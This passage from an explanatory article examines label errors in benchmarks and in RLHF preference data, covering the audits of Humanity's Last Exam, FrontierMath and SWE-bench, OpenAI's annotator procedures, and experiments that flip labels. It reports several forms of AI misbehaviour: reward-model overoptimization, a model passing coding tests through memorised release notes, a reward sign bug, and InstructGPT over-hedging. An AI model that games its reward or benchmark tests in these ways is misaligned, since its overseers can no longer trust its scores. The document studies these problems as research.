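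Confident learning has the same weakness because its model learns from the labels. If most annotators favour long answers, a model trained on their choices will give long answers a high probability. Their mistakes then look normal, and the labels of an annotator who correctly chose a short answer stand out. Cleaning the data this way could remove some of its best labels.

Experts found errors in 16% of the ImageNet photographs that the model had not flagged, so a model can miss many errors, although some of these were probably hard cases. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports a similar mismatch on CIFAR-10, where the errors flagged by confident learning did not closely match those that people recognized. Finding a shared mistake requires someone who doesn't make it, such as an expert with time to research the answer.

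### Expert questions with wrong answers

Experts make mistakes too, and those mistakes are harder to spot when the questions are difficult. Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 questions at the limits of academic knowledge. Subject-matter experts wrote the questions (*Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025), and the University of Sydney (2026) puts the number of experts who contributed at nearly 1,000.

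FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, used one of those agents and outside experts to check the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) summarizes the results. Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% or so depended on interpretation. The exam's makers later ran their own check and put the error rate at 18%. One of them, Scale AI, had already offered a bounty for reports of serious errors.

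Ríos traces the problem to how the makers selected questions. They wanted questions that current models got wrong. Suppose that 10 of every 100 submitted questions have a wrong official answer, and that models answer 80% of the sound questions correctly but never match a wrong official answer. Keeping only the questions that models fail would leave 18 sound ones and all 10 faulty ones, so about 36% of the exam would be faulty. Careful review could remove the faulty questions, but reviewers spent only a few minutes per question and did not have to verify the answer fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

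*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a project at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged the question, the official answer and the written reasoning separately, several models attempted each question eight times, and Alibaba's own reviewers made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain.

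Many repairs changed only the written reasoning, which isn't scored, so neither 46% nor 73% is an error rate. The models' accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on the questions where the team had changed the problem or the answer, and by roughly 8 to 11 points over all text-only questions. If the other questions contributed nothing to the rise, the team must have changed the problem or the answer in about a quarter of the text-only questions.

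The types of fault differed by subject. Of the mathematics questions that failed the first check, 37% had answers that were definitely wrong. In physics, engineering and the humanities, the reviewers more often could not decide. Some repairs are debatable. One question was about a technique in which a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. The task was to give the acceptance rate when both are the same model. The official answer was slightly less than 1, because a graphics chip computes the two passes slightly differently. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1. That is right for the algorithm on paper, but the question's author may have been describing what happens on real hardware.

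The effect on rankings resembled the one in ImageNet. The corrections did not reverse the order of any two models over the full set of text-only questions, but on the repaired questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third to first. Models also helped check and repair the answers, so some of the gain could come from corrections that favor answers that models tend to produce.

FrontierMath had stronger quality control at the start. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted its problems, which take researchers hours or days to solve. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people reviewed the flags, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reported 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. The hardest tier was no worse than the rest, with 19 of its 50 problems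 affected. Epoch's changelog doesn't separate wrong answers from badly posed questions. Scores rose, but models ranked in a broadly similar order, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch's announcements.

### Tests that reject good answers

Coding benchmarks replace the official answer with software tests. In SWE-bench, a model receives a bug report or feature request from a real open-source project and changes the code. The model passes if its code passes tests it can't see. The programmers who made the original fix usually wrote these tests to check their own solution.

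OpenAI knew that some SWE-bench tests were unfair, so in 2024 it had software engineers review 1,699 problems, with three reviewing each one, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a second review of 138 of the 500, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%), which is 16% of the benchmark even if the other 362 problems are all sound.

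In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests were too narrow. One test imported a function named "get_annotation", which the request never mentioned, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide. One request described a single mathematical bug, but the tests also covered two others that the original programmers had fixed at the same time. Another 5.1% had assorted problems. The engineers in 2024 had probably missed many of the narrow tests because the fault shows only when someone solves the problem in a different way, as a model does over dozens of attempts.

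A flawed test can also reward a model for recalling its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In its written reasoning for one of them, the model included a detail from the project's later release notes, which it had apparently seen in training. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

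In July 2026, about five months after the recommendation, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew it and estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 of them. AI agents then investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, which led to 200 being judged broken. Engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken.

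Some of those tasks are too easy. The engineers found that the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark was tests that checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. The best models had reached a pass rate of 80.3%, which would be impossible if 30% of tasks rejected every solution. Models must be passing some of the broken tasks, because the tests are lax or because the models guess or have memorized what the description left out.

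### Who checked the audits

Humanity's Last Exam has had the most scrutiny from separate organizations. FutureHouse, the exam's makers and Alibaba all found many faults, but their figures aren't directly comparable because they used different definitions and did not all examine the same questions. Alibaba also had an interest in the outcome, because its Qwen models were among those it tested.

OpenAI ran both coding audits itself, and it has some reason to find fault with tests its models fail. But several engineers judged each problem independently, and in the SWE-bench Verified audit another team rechecked every issue they raised. OpenAI also published examples, so anyone can compare the requests in them with the tests.

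Outsiders can check much less of FrontierMath. Epoch audited its own benchmark and has made only 12 of the 338 problems public, to keep the rest out of training data. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Readers have to trust that any corrected answers to the unpublished problems are right.

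## How OpenAI collected labels for summaries and InstructGPT

Nobody can look up which of two summaries is better, whereas an auditor can often establish the right answer to a benchmark question. In OpenAI's early RLHF projects, the researchers therefore used their own judgement as the standard and tried to find annotators who shared it. They described these efforts in three papers between 2019 and 2022. The earliest paper discusses bad labels most openly, and the researchers considered them the main limit on its results.

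### Summaries that copied the source

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2, one of OpenAI's early language models, to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Annotators from the data company Scale AI read each text with four summaries and chose the best one. The researchers explained the task to Scale with a few lines of guidelines and about 100 comparisons they had labelled themselves.

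OpenAI's researchers collected the labels online, meaning while the policy was still training. Annotators compared new summaries from the policy, and the researchers regularly retrained the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. This kept the reward model's training data up to date with the summaries the policy was producing.

After 60,000 labels, annotators preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the articles. Ziegler and colleagues found this worrying because the model had mostly learned to copy. It took whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for articles. A program that just returns the first three sentences of a text beat the model on 55% of the posts and 60% of the articles.

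Rewarding copying was partly reasonable. The researchers told annotators to penalise information that wasn't in the source, but didn't mention copying. When they checked 30 of the copying model's Reddit summaries, 26 were accurate, compared with 8 of 30 from a model trained to imitate human-written summaries. Even so, they concluded that annotators had not been judging the quality they wanted the model to learn. They suspected that some annotators mainly checked for copying because it was a quick way to confirm accuracy.

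The annotators may have been right about the news articles. The human-written summaries were highlights taken from news sites. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues later looked at 20 cases in which their own annotators had strongly preferred an article's first three sentences to the highlights. In 13 of them the highlights left out a key point, and in 10 they contained information that wasn't in the article.

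Scale did check its freelancers' work in 2019. A few trusted annotators labelled many items, and Scale mixed the ones that several of them agreed on into the freelancers' work as gold items. These all came from the original model, so as the policy's style changed, freelancers could in principle tell them from real work. Scale also needed time to identify a poor annotator, and by then the researchers might already have trained the reward model on that person's labels. If the trusted annotators took a shortcut themselves, Scale would have counted the resulting labels as correct.

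One accident showed how little say the annotators had. In an experiment on writing cheerful continuations of stories, a bug reversed the sign of the reward. The guidelines told annotators to reject sexually explicit text, so the reversed reward taught the policy to write only that. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. They suggested giving annotators a way to stop training, like the cord that lets any worker at Toyota stop the production line.

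### Batches, training and a shared chat room

For the second project, Stiennon and colleagues trained larger models to summarise Reddit posts and reorganised the labelling. They first compared many summaries themselves and discussed disagreements with a small group of annotators, then wrote guidelines for everyone else. The guidelines listed six criteria in rough order of importance, from whether a summary captured the essence of the post to whether it matched the post's style.

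OpenAI's researchers recruited annotators through the freelance marketplace Upwork and two labelling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. New annotators went through a paid training round. After some of the comparisons, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. Annotators were paid by the hour, so nobody earned more by rushing, although anyone who was too slow could lose the job.

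Before seeing the post, annotators had to write down what they thought each summary meant. This exposes ambiguities that someone who knows the story would miss. For example, "My brother told his boss he was moving away" doesn't make clear whether the brother or the boss is moving. Annotators then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how confident they were.

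The researchers also stopped collecting labels while the models were training. They sent labelers a large batch of comparisons, retrained the models on all the labels so far, and then sent another batch. This gave them time to find bad labels before using them.

Between 10% and 20% of each annotator's comparisons came from a shared pool, so the researchers could measure agreement and show annotators where they had differed from others. The researchers also labelled some comparisons themselves for the same purpose. Annotators could ask questions in a chat room or during office hours, and sometimes discussed disagreements with a researcher by video call. The researchers dismissed the weakest performers.

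The researchers also worried that annotators' standards might drift over the months, so most batches included comparisons between human-written summaries and summaries from one fixed model. Annotators preferred the model's summaries at a roughly constant rate. The whole process took thousands of hours of annotators' time and produced about 65,000 comparisons.

### Agreement with the researchers

The two projects' agreement figures aren't directly comparable, because chance agreement is 25% with four summaries and 50% with two. Kappa allows a rough comparison if annotators choose each option equally often:

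| Who labelled the same Reddit summaries | 2019, best of four | Kappa | 2020, better of two | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 61% | 0.48 | 73% | 0.46 |
| A researcher and an annotator | 38% | 0.17 | 77% | 0.54 |
| Two annotators | 46% | 0.28 | 72% | 0.44 |

The 2019 figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives 46%, not 38%, for agreement between researchers and annotators, which would make kappa 0.28. The appendix is probably right, because the 46% has a margin of two points, which is too narrow when the researchers labelled only 100 of these items.

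Researchers agreed with one another about equally well in both projects, so the task was probably about as hard. But annotators' agreement with researchers rose from far below that level to roughly the same level. The 77% is slightly high because it covers only summaries from one model, and Stiennon and colleagues estimated 73% over the whole training set. Both figures have margins of two to four points, so they don't show that annotators understood the task better than the researchers did.

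On the hardest pairs, the researchers agreed only about 65% of the time, but agreement reached about 95% when they had discussed the comparisons. Not all of their disagreement was a matter of taste. Some of them had presumably missed something the first time, though colleagues can also talk one another into a shared opinion.

Much of the annotators' remaining error looks random. Taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, close to the 78% expected if everyone were equally accurate and made mistakes independently. OpenAI still usually collected only one label per comparison, because it preferred to label more comparisons than to label each one more reliably.

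Leaving out labels that annotators had marked with low confidence made the reward model less accurate, even though those labels were less useful than the others. Leaving out labels from annotators who agreed less with the researchers did not improve it either. This would be expected if the errors were random, since a label that is right two times in three still carries information.

Annotators clearly preferred summaries from models trained on these labels. They chose summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters over human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human-written summaries. A model with 6.7 billion parameters trained this way reached about 70%, or 65% after a correction for its longer summaries.

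Despite this care and the labelers' high agreement with researchers, the reward model was still biased toward longer summaries. The researchers asked people to improve some summaries and then tested whether the larger reward model preferred the improved versions. When an improvement made the summary longer, the reward model and people both preferred it 89% of the time. When an improvement made it shorter, people still preferred it 76% of the time, but the reward model did so only about 65% of the time.

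### Choosing InstructGPT's annotators

InstructGPT had to answer many kinds of requests from OpenAI's customers, some of them on sensitive subjects. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale. They kept the group small so they could stay in close contact with people doing the work full time.

The screening had four parts. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model answers, and the researchers measured how often these labels matched their own. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded out of seven. Finally, candidates said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally select contractors by demographic group, so it used this question to assemble a team with a wider range of knowledge. The rough cut-offs were 75% agreement and a grade of six, but the final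 choice was subjective.

Such a test also screens out careful people who disagree with the researchers. This is acceptable when the task is to summarise a post faithfully, but harder to defend when the task includes deciding what counts as offensive.

The researchers also had to revise their questions. They originally asked annotators whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but annotators could only speculate about how somebody might use it. The researchers replaced this with narrower questions, such as whether the answer contained violent content or denigrated a protected group.

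OpenAI screened the annotators who produced the training data, but it also hired a second group from the same companies without screening them. The unscreened annotators agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened group. So screening did not obviously make labels more consistent, although the two groups may have judged pairs of different difficulty. The unscreened group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, the model it was built from, about as often as the screened group did.

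The researchers also split the training annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of annotators in their training set 72.4% of the time and those of the left-out group 69.6% of the time. They had therefore learned mostly what the annotators had in common, which could have been good judgement or a shared habit.

### Guidelines that changed after training

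While collecting the training labels, OpenAI told annotators to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first on most tasks, because those were what the researchers ultimately cared about.

Suppose a customer asks for a leaflet claiming that a herbal tea cures flu. One answer is a persuasive leaflet, and the other says the tea doesn't cure flu and offers to describe it accurately. An annotator correctly following the training guidelines would probably choose the leaflet, while one correctly following the evaluation guidelines would choose the correction.

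Ouyang and colleagues did not put harmlessness first in training because that would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests, and they had not yet worked out which ones. A model could also learn to refuse harmless requests. But the reward model had to learn from the labels it was given, and the researchers thought InstructGPT's greatest limitation was perhaps its tendency to follow harmful instructions. When they told it to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size.

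The guidelines may also have caused a smaller fault, InstructGPT's tendency to hedge too much. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to say, and listed them. The researchers suspected that this came partly from their instruction to reward epistemic humility (being open about what one doesn't know). If so, the annotators who followed the guidelines most faithfully all erred toward rewarding too much hedging.

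### Whose preferences InstructGPT learned

Ouyang and colleagues trained the model on the preferences of a particular group doing a paid job under OpenAI's instructions, and they were careful not to claim that these were human preferences in general. Of the 19 annotators who answered a voluntary survey, about 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Roughly three-quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree.

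The researchers' own preferences influenced the result through the guidelines and their answers to questions about hard cases. Customers, also an unusual group, influenced it by writing most of the prompts. For most of the project, OpenAI chose its customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees, so the group leaned towards OpenAI's networks. The paper does not claim that any of these people were the right ones to ask.

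The researchers also acknowledged that most comparisons had only one label, because more would have cost too much. This made it difficult to see where annotators disagreed. They suggested that for text affecting a minority group, giving more weight to annotators from that group might be better than following the average preference. This requires knowing who labelled what and collecting several labels for each contested pair, which is more work than keeping 40 people in close agreement.

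### How much of the gain came from the labels

Stiennon and colleagues improved the labelling, but they also used larger models, adjusted the reinforcement-learning method, and started from a model that had already learned to imitate human-written summaries. Better labelling may therefore not account for all of the improvement between 2019 and 2020.

That starting point alone could explain much of the drop in copying. Ziegler and colleagues had also tried it, and whole-sentence copying of Reddit posts fell from 71% to 6%. Yet in 80% of cases, their annotators preferred the model that copied more. Their labels still rewarded copying, and the better starting point had only reduced how much the policy copied.

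Summaries that no language model wrote provide better evidence that the labels improved. In 2019, annotators preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to the human-written summary 97% of the time. In 2020, summaries made by copying sentences from the post did poorly. The annotators can't account for all of this change, because the 2020 researchers had also removed human-written summaries that were very short or very long, and the very short ones were usually bad. But the size of the reversal suggests that annotators were judging differently.

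Even if the labels were better, they may not have been the best use of the money. Annotators could have spent the same thousands of hours writing good summaries for a model to imitate. Stiennon and colleagues did not test this because it would have cost too much. Their result shows that training on preference labels beats imitating summaries that Reddit users happened to write, which is a weaker baseline.

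InstructGPT allows a somewhat cleaner comparison, because the researchers trained the same GPT-3 model in different ways. They trained two versions on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, two collections of public language datasets. Another version learned only to imitate answers that OpenAI's annotators had written for the purpose, using about 13,000 prompts. Despite their much larger datasets, the FLAN model won only 30% of its direct comparisons with this version, and the T0 model won 27%.

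The public datasets contained many tasks such as classification, while customers mostly wanted help with open-ended writing and brainstorming. The 13,000 prompts were closer to what the evaluation tested, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI's annotators were more careful.

The full InstructGPT model, which also learned from the preference labels, beat the imitation-only version 73% of the time. Both started from the same GPT-3 model, so model size can't explain the gain. But the gain reflects the effect of reinforcement learning as well as that of the labels, and the judges came from the same companies as the labelers.

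None of the three projects included a comparison between a model trained on careful labels and an otherwise identical one trained on careless labels. The papers make a good case that label quality matters a great deal when it is as poor as it was in 2019, but they provide much less evidence about how much a team gains by raising agreement from, say, 73% to 80%.

### What OpenAI has disclosed since

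OpenAI published both the comparisons and the procedure from its 2020 project, so outsiders can inspect it in unusual detail. Chalkidis found no comparable account of OpenAI's annotators for any model from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Some developers of open datasets have since published fuller protocols.

OpenAI has still released some evidence about the quality of its later data. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained language models to point out faults in other models' answers. These critics found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data rated "flawless". Most of the tasks did not involve code, even though the critics had been trained on code. The findings show that wrong ratings had survived OpenAI's checks, though a count of errors doesn't give the error rate.

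The same work suggests why close contact with annotators may no longer be enough. The critics caught more bugs in code than the contractors OpenAI paid to review it, so some errors were apparently too hard for those contractors to find. The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could mislead a reviewer who trusted them. Contractors working with critics found about as many bugs as the critics alone and reported fewer false ones.

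A chat room and clear guidelines can bring annotators' judgement closer to the researchers', but they can't help much when neither group can see what is wrong with an answer. Outsiders don't know how often that happens in OpenAI's current labelling, or whether the company still trains and monitors its annotators as it did for InstructGPT.

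## Experiments that flip preference labels on purpose

To measure how much bad labels harm a model, researchers have used a large reward model to label pairs of answers, treated its labels as correct, flipped a known share of them and trained on the result. A more direct test would train the same model twice, once on careful human labels and once on careless ones. But collecting both sets is more expensive, and nobody would know exactly how many labels in either set were wrong.

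### How a wrong label reaches the policy

Suppose a user asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. One answer gives two weeks, without qualification. The other gives a few days at most, depending on how quickly the rice cooled. An annotator in a hurry picks the two-week answer. Training on that label moves the reward model's scores in the wrong direction for both answers and for similar ones, such as other short or confident-sounding answers. Reinforcement learning then passes the error on to the policy, whereas DPO trains the policy directly on the wrong label.

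One wrong label among tens of thousands makes hardly any difference. The effect of many wrong labels depends on what they have in common, because most pairs get only one label and a reward model has to learn from resemblances between pairs. If the wrongly chosen answers have little in common, their effects on the scores mostly cancel out. If most of them sound confident, they raise the scores of confident-sounding answers in general.

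### Flipping a fixed share of labels

Let p be the probability that a careful annotator prefers answer A to answer B, and suppose that each label flips with probability e, whatever the answers contain. The dataset records a win for A if the annotator preferred A and the label survived, or if the annotator preferred B and the label flipped. So

observed rate = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

With p = 0.9 and e = 0.2, the observed rate is 0.74. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between two scores is the logarithm of the odds. A rate of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 and a gap of 2.20 points, while a rate of 0.74 gives a gap of 1.05. The gap shrinks by more than half, but A still scores higher, as it does for any e below 0.5.

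| Share of labels flipped | Observed rate (true rate 0.9) | Reward gap | Labels needed, relative to clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 2.20 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 1.52 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 1.05 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 0.66 | 0.66 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 0.58 | 0.32 | 25 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | no number is enough |

Gaps shrink the most for clear preferences. With 20% of labels flipped, the observed rate can't exceed 0.8, so no gap can exceed 1.39 points. The gap for a pair that careful annotators would decide 99 to 1 falls from 4.60 points to 1.35, not much more than the 1.05 for a pair they would decide 90 to 10.

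The last column of the table covers small preferences, which are harder to detect when labels are flipped. Flipping a fraction e of the labels shrinks the gap between the observed rate and an even split from p − 0.5 to (1 − 2e)(p − 0.5). Chance variation falls only with the square root of the number of labels, so the number needed grows as 1/(1 − 2e)². A 55–45 preference takes about 400 labels to be two standard errors from an even split. With 20% of labels flipped, it takes about 1,100.

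This gives a rough way to compare improving labels with collecting more of them. If annotators err independently at the same rate e, and both options come up equally often, (1 − 2e)² equals Cohen's kappa. Under these assumptions, raising agreement from 73% to 80% raises kappa from 0.46 to 0.60, which helps about as much as collecting 30% more labels.

The same arithmetic supports OpenAI's decision to collect only one label for most comparisons in its summarization project. Taking the majority of three labels raises accuracy from 84% to 93%. Each pair labelled this way is worth about 1.6 pairs with a single label, but costs as much to label as three.

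### When the flips lean one way

The flip rate can also depend on the answers. Suppose annotators generally judge well, but 60% of labels flip whenever the worse answer sounds more confident. (Experiments with real annotators have found a tendency in this direction.) For those pairs, a true rate of 0.9 becomes 0.6 + (1 − 1.2) × 0.9 = 0.42. The fitted gap is −0.32, so the worse answer scores higher.

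Collecting more data of the same kind makes the worse answer more likely to win the majority. With 100 labels on such pairs, the better answer would still win a majority about 4% of the time, but with 1,000 labels it would win less than once in a million.

A low overall error rate can hide reversed preferences in some of the pairs. Suppose the worse answer sounds more confident in one pair out of five, and 12% of all labels flip, all of them in those pairs. These flips reverse the order in that fifth of the pairs, whereas the same number spread evenly would do little harm, lowering the observed rate at which labelers prefer the better answer from 0.9 to 0.8.

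### What optimization adds

A policy trained to get high scores tends to produce answers that the reward model overrates. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how much damage this does.

The researchers used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as a "gold" standard in place of human annotators. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They kept a tenth of the labels for testing and used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized answers against a proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the one the proxy scores highest is selected. Both the proxy and the gold model scored the results.

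The proxy score kept rising with more optimization, but the gold score rose to a peak and then fell, a pattern called overoptimization. One test question was a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten answers, "A sponge" had the highest proxy score; among 100, a muddled sentence about a tornado did. The top answer's proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while its gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Results for single questions are erratic (among 30,000 answers, the top one was about potholes and had a slightly higher gold score than the sponge), but averages over many questions followed smooth curves.

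The researchers plotted these curves against how far the policy had moved from its starting point. They measured this with the KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities diverge. If d is its square root, the gold score is roughly

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the initial improvement and β describes how strongly overoptimization lowers the score. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the policy could gain more from them before the gold score began to fall. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

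More labels also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. Training on four times as many different comparisons helped, but training on the same ones four times instead of once didn't. The researchers found no clean formula for the effect of the number of labels, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also points out this gap.

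In the main results, the answer with the higher gold score always won, so every label was right by the experiment's own standard. The gold score still fell because the proxy was an imperfect copy of the gold model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton also drew labels at random according to the gold scores, but report only that this gave noisier results. They acknowledge that in real projects the labels can also differ from what people actually want, and that their experiment does not capture this extra source of overoptimization.

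Their discussion does help explain why the kind of error matters. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise both follow bell curves. Choosing answers with higher proxy scores then always raises the average gold score, but by less than the proxy score rises. If the noise has half the variance of the gold score, each extra proxy point adds two-thirds of a point to the gold score on average.

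The researchers mainly attribute the downturn to answers unlike those in the training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, a proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Labels that wrongly favour length or confidence would create a similar weakness even for answers like those in the training data.

A penalty for moving away from the starting model, OpenAI's usual safeguard, did not help much. It worked like stopping training early, and at any given distance from the starting model, the gold score was no better than without the penalty, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. Overoptimization also occurs in DPO, which has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits the results of DPO and related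 methods when GPT-4 judges the outputs. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes tests of optimization against small proxy reward models trained with 25% or 35% of the labels wrong. At both noise levels, combining several proxies worked better than using one. At 25%, the policy's performance stayed close to its best even after 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. This makes sense if the proxies make different mistakes. But if the labels favour confident answers, every proxy trained on them will probably favour them too.

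### From 5% to 50% wrong labels

Three Google researchers, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), ran the most systematic experiment with flipped labels in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. For each of two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and answering requests from Anthropic's helpfulness data, they trained a gold reward model with 11 billion parameters on the existing human labels. A smaller language model (770 million parameters) wrote eight answers to each prompt, which the researchers grouped into four pairs. The gold model labelled the pairs, and the researchers corrupted between 5% and 50% of the labels before using them to train the smaller model with DPO. They measured success by how often the gold model scored the trained model's answer above the starting model's.

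They produced wrong labels in three ways:

- flipping each label with the same probability
- choosing the winner at random, with odds that depend on the gap between the gold scores, so that close pairs go wrong more often
- adding random noise to each answer's gold score before comparing

When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, raising the error rate by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still beat the starting model more than half the time with 45% of labels wrong, but did slightly worse than the starting model with 50% wrong.

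The 1/(1 − 2e)² rule helps explain this shape. By this rule, 100,000 labels with 30% flipped carry about as much information as 16,000 clean ones. With 40% flipped, they carry about as much as 4,000, and with 45%, only 1,000. A team with plenty of labels can tolerate the early losses, but as the flip rate rises, too little information eventually remains to learn from.

Gao, Alon and Metzler estimate that 20–40% of labels are wrong in practice, based on how often annotators, reward models and AI judges disagreed with a reference judgement. That figure includes real disagreement as well as error. If it is roughly right, most projects are in the range where win rate falls slowly as errors increase. A team that cut its random errors from 16% to 11%, equivalent to raising agreement from 73% to 80%, might gain less than five points of win rate. That seems modest for the effort, although a team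 with 45% errors would gain far more from the same reduction.

The researchers also found that the three kinds of error did about equal harm, and concluded that the error rate matters rather than the type. This is true of the kinds they tested, but all three are random in the sense that they don't favour long answers, confident answers or any other sort. None of them makes the worse answer more likely than not to win a given pair, as the 60% flips above do.

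In this experiment, a label is correct if it matches what the gold model would choose. That model was trained on human labels that contained errors, and it also judged the final answers. A bias in those human labels would therefore count as good judgement both in the experiment's labels and in its final evaluation.

Attempts to limit the damage had mixed results. Holding the model closer to its starting point did not generally help, and neither did dropout, a standard way to keep a network from memorizing its data. Removing pairs whose gold scores were close sometimes helped. A threshold that removed more than half of the pairs improved performance for both kinds of error that fall mainly on close pairs. It did not help with uniform flips, because the remaining pairs contained the same share of them. Very strict filtering left too little data and hurt performance in every case.

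Real projects would struggle to copy even the successful version, because the researchers used the gold scores to decide which pairs were close. A team that already had those scores wouldn't need the labels.

### Reversing suspicious labels

Without a gold model, a team has to use the labels themselves to find the doubtful ones. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) did this with Anthropic's preference data in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. They trained ten reward models on the same pairs in different random orders. For each pair, they measured preference strength as the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's, averaged over the ten models.

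In one pair, a user asked for a singer's home address. The annotator chose the refusal over an answer that gave an address, and the strength was 9.16. In another, a user asked for a running routine, both answers were just questions about what kind the user wanted, and the strength was 0.003. For about a quarter of the pairs, the average was below zero, meaning that on average the models scored the rejected answer higher even though they had trained on these labels.

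The researchers compared this measure with GPT-4's choices on pairs they had held back from training. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest strength and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. For pairs with strength near zero, it agreed 54.4% of the time, little better than chance.

They next sorted the training data by strength, cut it into ten equal parts and trained a separate reward model on each. The two weakest parts produced models that did worse than chance on held-out pairs, the next two produced models at about chance level, and the other six produced useful models. When the researchers reversed the labels in the two weakest parts and retrained, those models improved markedly. Reliably wrong labels contain as much information as correct ones if someone can identify them.

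Cleaning the labels also made reinforcement learning steadier. The researchers deliberately trained the policies without a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The policy's drift sped up and fluctuated late in training when the reward model was trained on the original labels, but grew evenly when the researchers cleaned the labels or softened the targets for suspicious pairs. GPT-4 judged the policies from these modified reward models clearly better on harmful prompts, with a smaller improvement on ordinary requests.

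On the original held-out labels, reward models trained without any cleaning scored higher than those trained with it. Wang and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to errors that the training and test labels share, and they put more trust in labels from GPT-4. They may well be right, but GPT-4 also judged the final policies. If GPT-4 and the annotators judge by different criteria, moving the labels towards GPT-4's judgments would produce the same pattern.

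The ten reward models have the same weakness as confident learning, because they all learned from the labels they are used to check. If most annotators share a bias, the models can flag a careful annotator's correct label as suspect, and flipping that label does more harm than removing it.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

Another approach leaves the labels alone and changes the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that every label has flipped with the same known probability e. Their corrected loss for a pair is

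[(1 − e) × loss with the label as recorded − e × loss with the label reversed] / (1 − 2e)

If the model already scores the better answer in a pair two points higher, the ordinary loss is 0.13 with the right label and 2.13 with the wrong one. When a fifth of labels are flipped (e = 0.2), the corrected losses are −0.54 and 2.79. The average corrected loss is then 0.8 × (−0.54) + 0.2 × 2.79 = 0.13, the same as the ordinary loss without flips.

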